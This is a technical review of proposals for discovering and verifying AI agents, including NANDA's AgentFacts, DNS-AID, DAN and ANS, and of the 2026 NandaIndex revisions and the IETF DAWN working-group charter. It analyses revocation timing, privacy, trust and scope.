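Revocation can take effect in under a second, but only under demanding conditions. The issuer has to discover the problem and publish a new revocation list almost instantly, and caches must not serve the old one. The client has to read AgentFacts, download the list just before it acts and stop if the download fails. During a long session, it has to repeat the check at least once a second or receive an alert from the issuer. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* mentions "revocation events", which could be such alerts, but neither it nor *Beyond DNS* specifies how issuers would send them.

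Without alerts, a client that checked every second would make 86,400 downloads a day from each issuer it relied on. Longley and colleagues report that a list with few revocations compresses to a few hundred bytes. At 300 bytes, the downloads would total about 26 megabytes a day. A list with many revocations could be close to its full 16 kilobytes, or about 1.4 gigabytes a day. Checking only at the start of each session would add only one download, which would take roughly 130 milliseconds if the dataset-registry test described earlier is a fair guide.

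Short-lived credentials shift the work to issuers. A billion agents with one five-minute credential each would need about 3.3 million new signatures a second. That is slightly more than the 2.8 million updates a second that the short index record is meant to avoid, although many issuers would share the signing. An issuer could keep signing the same finding without repeating its audit every five minutes, but it would have to keep its signing key on a machine that is always online, where the key is easier to steal.

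Strict checking also makes agents depend on their issuers being online. Under the W3C standard, failing to retrieve the revocation list produces an error. If clients then refuse to connect, an outage at one issuer makes every agent it has certified unusable to them. If they continue with an old list, an intruder can prolong the fraud by blocking access to the new one. The paper lists offline verification as an advantage of its design, but an offline client can check only the signature and expiry date, not whether the issuer has just revoked the credential.

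A request made just before a connection weakens privacy because it reveals when a client is about to use an agent. The W3C standard limits what the issuer can learn by requiring at least 131,072 positions in a list, unless a particular field sets a different minimum. The issuer sees that someone has downloaded the list but not which credential they wanted to check. Small issuers can still narrow this down. If an auditor has certified only forty agents, it knows the client is interested in one of those forty, however many unused positions the list contains. Longley and colleagues recommend that clients keep copies of lists and download them through intermediaries that hide who is asking, but keeping copies conflicts with a one-second limit.

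They also warn that a client that can check a credential's status almost in real time can keep watching it. A competitor could use this to see as soon as an auditor suspends an agent's certificate.

The agent could send the client a signed copy of the list, so the client wouldn't have to contact the issuer. In the noon example, however, the intruder controls the agent's server and would send the copy from 11:59, on which the credential is still valid. To be safe, the client would have to require a newer copy.

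### The guarantee and the sample document

The abstract of *Beyond DNS* includes "sub-second revocation and key rotation" among its "five concrete guarantees", but the section on future work contradicts this by listing revocation protocols among what Raskar and colleagues still have to formalise. The paper gives no procedure for key rotation (replacing a key with a new one) and reports no measurements of revocation. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, which Raskar co-wrote, repeats the one-second and five-minute figures without testing them.

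The sample document falls even further short of the guarantee. Its certificate lasts a year, and the document has no signature, no TTL and no field showing where to check for revocation. A developer who copied it would publish a description that clients could read but not verify. The certificate also predates the last audit by 17 days, so it can't be based on that audit.

Nexartis' *AgentFacts Format*, a public copy of the format's code repository, includes an example with a more independent certificate. The provider is "Enterprise AI Corp" and the certifier is "AI Safety Council". But this certificate also lasts a year, and the example lacks the same three fields.

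These omissions would be fairly easy to fix. The W3C formats already have places for a signature, an expiry date and a link to a status list, so an issuer could put the year-long finding inside a credential that lasts five minutes. The paper would still have to specify how often clients must check the list, and whether they may connect to an agent when the list is unavailable.

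## Comparison with DNS-based discovery, and how the proposal changed in 2026

An owner with a domain can already publish AgentFacts on their own site, so the question is whether clients need a new index to find it. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* counts about half a dozen proposals for making agents findable through DNS. Three of them, DNS-AID, Verisign's DAN and the Agent Name Service (ANS), show the main options. All three are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it.

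### Three designs that keep DNS

DNS-AID, described in *DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026), uses an existing DNS record type called SVCB (Service Binding). The owner of example.com publishes an SVCB record for each agent, for instance at translator.example.com. One query returns the server's name and port, the agent's protocol and the location of a descriptor such as an Agent Card. The server can belong to a hosting company. A client that knows the company but not the agent looks up a fixed name, _index._agents.example.com, which leads to the company's own list of agents. Finding an agent by ability alone, without a company in mind, is out of scope.

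The record can also hold a hash of the descriptor, and a client must reject a descriptor that doesn't match. This protects against tampering, but the owner must then update the DNS record every time the descriptor changes. A client that cached the old record for an hour would reject the new descriptor until the cached copy expired. An owner can avoid this by leaving out the hash and signing the descriptor instead.

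Mozley and colleagues recommend DNSSEC, which digitally signs DNS records so that a client can confirm they came from whoever controls the domain. They warn that the records are not "a trust signal in their own right", since a genuine record can lead to a malicious agent. John Zinky of Akamai, who contributed to the draft, also led the work on the NANDA Adaptive Resolver.

*DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)*, by Seethiraju, Thakar and other Verisign engineers (2026), proposes two new DNS record types. An AIDISCA record holds an agent's protocol, a short list of its abilities, its endpoint and a fingerprint of the certificate or key that the endpoint must present. An AIINDEX record lists the agents that a domain chooses to advertise. The design requires DNSSEC, and clients must discard any record that fails DNSSEC validation.

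Seethiraju and colleagues put everything in one record because each extra lookup takes time, and if one fails, the client has only part of what it needs. This objection applies to both the NANDA Index and DNS-AID. The drawback of their design is that a new endpoint requires a new DNS record, and their example has a TTL of 60 seconds. A single record also helps less with A2A agents, because their clients still have to download an Agent Card to learn the details.

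ANS concentrates on identity. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe a registration like this:

1. The owner submits a domain, a version number and at least one endpoint to a registration authority.
2. The authority checks that the owner controls the domain, using the same automated test as many web certificate authorities.
3. The authority obtains a certificate for this version of the agent. It also obtains an ordinary web certificate for the domain, or accepts one that the owner already has.
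4. The authority enters the registration in a public log designed to expose any later alteration.
5. The authority sends the certificates to the owner, who publishes DNS records that point to the agent's metadata file and its log entry.

Any change to the agent's software or abilities requires a new version and a new registration. An auditor can therefore say which version they examined, and the log supplies some of the history that *Beyond DNS* found missing from DNS. But the log records only what owners declare, so an owner who swaps the model without registering the change keeps a valid certificate. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running software to future work.

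The paper opens with an example in which a payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier and encounters an impostor using a similar-looking domain. Basic registration would not stop this fraud, because the impostor controls the similar domain and can register it too. The payment agent would need to know the supplier's real domain or check an optional identifier for the legal entity behind the agent it is dealing with.

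ANS is already running. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, offers a searchable registry and a public log through *Discover Verified AI Agents*. It promises "no more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does". The promise about what an agent does goes beyond the draft, in which the authority establishes who an agent is but does not judge how it behaves.

| | NANDA Index (2025) | DNS-AID | DAN | ANS |
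|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the name | The index operator or a linked registry | The domain owner | The domain owner | The domain owner, after a check by the registration authority |
| Where changing data lives | AgentFacts | Connection details in DNS, abilities in a descriptor | The DNS record | A metadata file, with a new registration for each version |
| What a client can verify | Who signed each claim | With DNSSEC, that the domain's controller published the record | The same, and that the endpoint has the right key | Control of the domain and the declared version |
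| How withdrawal works | The issuer revokes a credential | The owner deletes the record, and stored copies expire | The owner deletes the record, and stored copies expire | The authority revokes the registration and logs it |
| Who is left out | Agents too short-lived to register | People who can't publish agent records in DNS | Those people, and domains without DNSSEC | People without a domain, and agents too short-lived to register |

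Courtney and colleagues want an ANS registration authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour, with a median activation time of under two minutes. That would be fast enough for a supplier's invoicing agent but too slow for a helper that runs for three seconds. They also want a revoked identity certificate to appear as revoked in under five minutes, which is close to the lifetime of NANDA's short-lived credentials.

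### DNS can hold the pointer too

The 2025 design's most useful idea is to separate a stable record from a changing document. DNS can do this as well. Suppose the translation agent's owner publishes a DNS-AID record for translator.example.com with the address of its AgentFacts and a TTL of one hour, as in the sample AgentAddr record. A client looks up the name, downloads AgentFacts, checks the credentials, chooses an endpoint and connects. An index lookup follows the same steps, except that the client starts by querying the index instead of DNS.

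When the translator moves or gains a skill, the owner edits AgentFacts and does not change the DNS record. Auditors can sign and revoke their findings as before. The DNS record could also point to a copy of AgentFacts on a third party's server, although the DNS resolver would still see which name the client asked for, much as the index operator would. Mozley and colleagues have Agent Cards in mind, but their descriptor field also allows other machine-readable descriptions.

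So the split between index and metadata does not by itself justify leaving DNS. DNS also works well when a client already knows whom it wants to deal with. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an IETF survey draft, gives the example of a travel agent that uses a hotel chain's domain name to look for the chain's booking agent.

The case for a separate index is stronger when there is no domain to start from. Domain companies such as Verisign and GoDaddy make money from domain names, so they have little commercial reason to solve that problem. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* raises the question of how such commercial interests might shape agent identity. The companies' designs can still be good, but they all require somebody to own a domain.

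### From replacing DNS to filling a gap

In 2025 Raskar criticized DNS more strongly than his design required. *NANDA Quilt of Registries and Verified AgentFacts*, a web copy of the paper, argues that an open internet of agents "cannot be realized within the constraints of DNS". But in the abstract, Raskar and colleagues promised the design's benefits "without abandoning existing web infrastructure".

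By 2026 the proposal had settled on the second idea. *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web*, a preprint by Raskar and others, argues that what is missing is "not another discovery protocol but a resolution layer". The index, now written NandaIndex, would take an agent's name, tell the client which discovery system to use and leave the rest to that system. It adds no new schema, and its records replace the 2025 AgentAddr format with AI Catalog, a draft format for listing agents and tools.

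*Federated Resolution for AI Agent Discovery Using AI Catalog and NandaIndex* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 19 July 2026) specified the switchboard as a protocol in which an index could send a client to DNS-AID, a search service, a company gateway, a national or telecom registry, or another index. Because one referral could lead to another, clients had to check for loops and, by default, stop after eight steps.

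The index adds little when a name already contains a domain. In one of the draft's examples, a customer's agent tries to reach refunds@skyblue-air.example, and the index directs it to query DNS under skyblue-air.example. The agent could have read the domain from the address and queried DNS without the index, and under the draft, clients should try that first anyway. The index would be more useful for an identifier without a domain, such as an account in a telecom operator's directory.

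A day later Raskar and colleagues published a revision without the switchboard. A registry may now return only an agent's descriptor, its owner's catalog, or a gateway the owner has authorised. It must not refer the client to DNS-AID or to another registry. SkyBlue's customers go straight to DNS, and NandaIndex serves people and businesses that lack a usable DNS setup.

The revision also drops most of the "quilt". Registries don't forward queries or exchange records, and each client uses the registry named in its settings. If a business registers with one registry and a customer's agent consults another, the agent won't find the business. The business would have to register with several, or the market would have to settle on one, which is the concentration Raskar set out to avoid. Raskar and colleagues leave links between registries to a possible future document.

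In return, the revision makes names much clearer. The 2025 paper gave no way to decide whether the airline or the tap maker should get @delta. The revision relies on identifiers that people already hold, such as domains, email addresses and platform accounts, and tells registries to avoid giving organisation names to whoever asks first. It also adds rules for comparing names. For example, software must compare the domain part of an address by DNS rules and must not assume that capital letters before the @ sign are irrelevant.

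### Moon Bakery's ordering agent

The revision's main example is a small business that owns moon-bakery.example but uses managed hosting and has published no agent records. One company hosts its Agent Card and a cloud provider runs the agent. The process works as follows:

1. The bakery asks a registry to list orders@moon-bakery.example.
2. The registry checks the bakery's connection to the domain through a challenge on its website, which leaves a proof file at a standard address.
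3. The registry stores an entry that links the name to the hosted Agent Card. The entry also gives the location of the proof and an address for checking whether the registry has revoked the link.
4. A customer's agent sends the name to its chosen registry and receives the entry.
5. The agent checks the proof and the revocation status, then downloads the card.
6. The card supplies the address of the running agent. The customer's agent connects after any login or permission checks.

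Raskar and colleagues call this proof "authority evidence", meaning evidence that somebody entitled to use a name has approved the link. They require it because a registry listing alone doesn't prove that approval. A fraudster could submit a properly signed entry that links the bakery's name to the fraudster's own card, and a careless or dishonest registry could accept it. A customer's agent that checked only the registry's signature would then send its order, and perhaps its payment, to the fraudster.

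The example doesn't show what the proof file contains, so we can't tell whether the evidence prevents this. If the file proves only that the bakery controls its domain, a dishonest registry could cite the same file beside the fraudster's card. The draft requires evidence to connect the name to the target or to an authorised publisher, so the file should name the real card's address or the company that hosts it. A hash of the card would give stronger protection, but the bakery would have to update the proof whenever the card changed.

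The two July versions also differ on who vouches for the bakery. In the 19 July version, the bakery itself issues the evidence and keeps the revocation list on its own site, while in the 20 July version the registry does both. The later version is easier for a small business but makes customers depend more on the registry, which is somewhat at odds with the rule that a listing alone proves nothing.

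The example has a more basic problem, because a bakery that can put a proof file on its website can probably put an AI Catalog there too, with a single entry that points to the hosted card. Customers could then find the agent from the domain without a registry. Raskar and colleagues treat a one-off challenge as easier than maintaining a discovery service, but a short catalog is also just a file. They also say clients should prefer the bakery's own listing if it later publishes one.

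The second example is stronger. John has the mailbox john@example.net, but his email provider controls example.net, so he can't publish DNS records or files there. An identity service confirms that the account is his and authorises a link to his hosted Agent Card, with evidence that expires after three months. Control of the provider's domain would not be enough to authorise the link, because the provider could otherwise create an agent in John's name without asking him. But the identity service in the example is under the provider's domain, so John still needs the provider's cooperation unless a registry accepts other proof that he controls the mailbox.

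### What became of AgentFacts

The revised draft mentions AgentFacts only as background. Its registries return Agent Cards, descriptions of Model Context Protocol servers and similar files. A registry could return AgentFacts as another documented type of descriptor, but Raskar and colleagues don't define that type, and they exclude agent reputation from the protocol. A client that follows the draft can check that Moon Bakery approved a card, but it can't find out whether anyone has tested the ordering agent unless the card leads to that evidence.

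The project has kept AgentFacts, however. In their 2026 talk, Raskar and Gorskikh called the signed AgentFacts record "what makes discovery trustworthy". They sent people without a domain to Host39, a website where an owner fills in an AgentFacts form, receives a hosted Agent Card and publishes it to the index. Large companies would run their own catalogs, and existing websites could connect through DNS-AID "later". A project profile published alongside the talk mentions events of August 2026 and still describes a lean index that points to AgentFacts.

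The talk doesn't make clear how Agent Cards and AgentFacts are related. In one part the index returns an Agent Card, and in another it returns AgentFacts tailored to whoever is asking. Owners also describe their own agents on the Host39 form, and Raskar and Gorskikh acknowledge in the written version of their talk that a signature doesn't settle whether to trust them. Host39 would need to include outside auditors' findings to offer more than a signed Agent Card.

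### The Vienna meeting and the DAWN charter

On 21 July, the day after the revision, the IETF held a session in Vienna on whether to form a working group on agent discovery. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), Raskar asked what a hybrid of DNS and other methods would look like. He pointed to cases where different parties control an agent's identity, description and running software, which is Moon Bakery's situation.

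Eric Rescorla said that discovery at internet scale was "not plausible" and called the choice of DNS a "comically premature question". Jonathan Rosenberg considered global discovery unsolvable and wanted to limit the work to a single domain or organisation, where existing directory systems already meet much of the need.

Their objection is strongest against open-ended search. Rescorla's example was a client asking who on the internet can translate French into English, which would require somebody to collect, compare and rank claims from everywhere. Raskar's revised draft excludes such searches and starts from a name the client already has. Looking up one name is a far easier problem, and DNS already does it. But Rosenberg's narrower limit would also exclude a customer of Moon Bakery, because the customer and the bakery belong to different organisations.

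Other speakers wanted discovery to work for people without domains. Steven Mih said that many of the agents he deals with have no domain name and asked that their owners not become "second class citizens with trust". Sam Betts noted that some people have neither a domain nor a web server and would need another way to be found. Pradyumna Chari, Raskar's co-author, raised the case of consumer services whose parties don't share domains or hosting.

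The revision came out the day before the meeting, so the meeting can't have prompted it. Raskar and colleagues say they narrowed the draft intentionally and list the changes, but they don't explain why they dropped the switchboard overnight.

The IETF approved a working group in October. The charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), gives the group, known as DAWN, three settings to work on:

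- a local network, such as all the agents in a shop
- an organisation, such as the agents available to its employees
- parties that already cooperate and trust each other across the internet, such as example.org and its customers

DAWN will consider DNS and mDNS, a version of DNS for local networks, as foundations, but the charter doesn't commit it to either. DAWN has to define the minimum public information a client needs about an agent, including its type, how to reach it and which protocol it uses. The charter excludes searching the wider internet, managing agents' identities and evaluating trust, at least in the first phase.

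Moon Bakery's regular customers might fit the third setting, but a stranger's agent probably would not. Checking that John owns his mailbox looks like identity management, and judging an auditor's claim in AgentFacts is trust evaluation, so both appear to be outside DAWN's scope for now. The charter allows discovery through referrals, which leaves some room for the kind of redirection that Raskar and colleagues removed in July.
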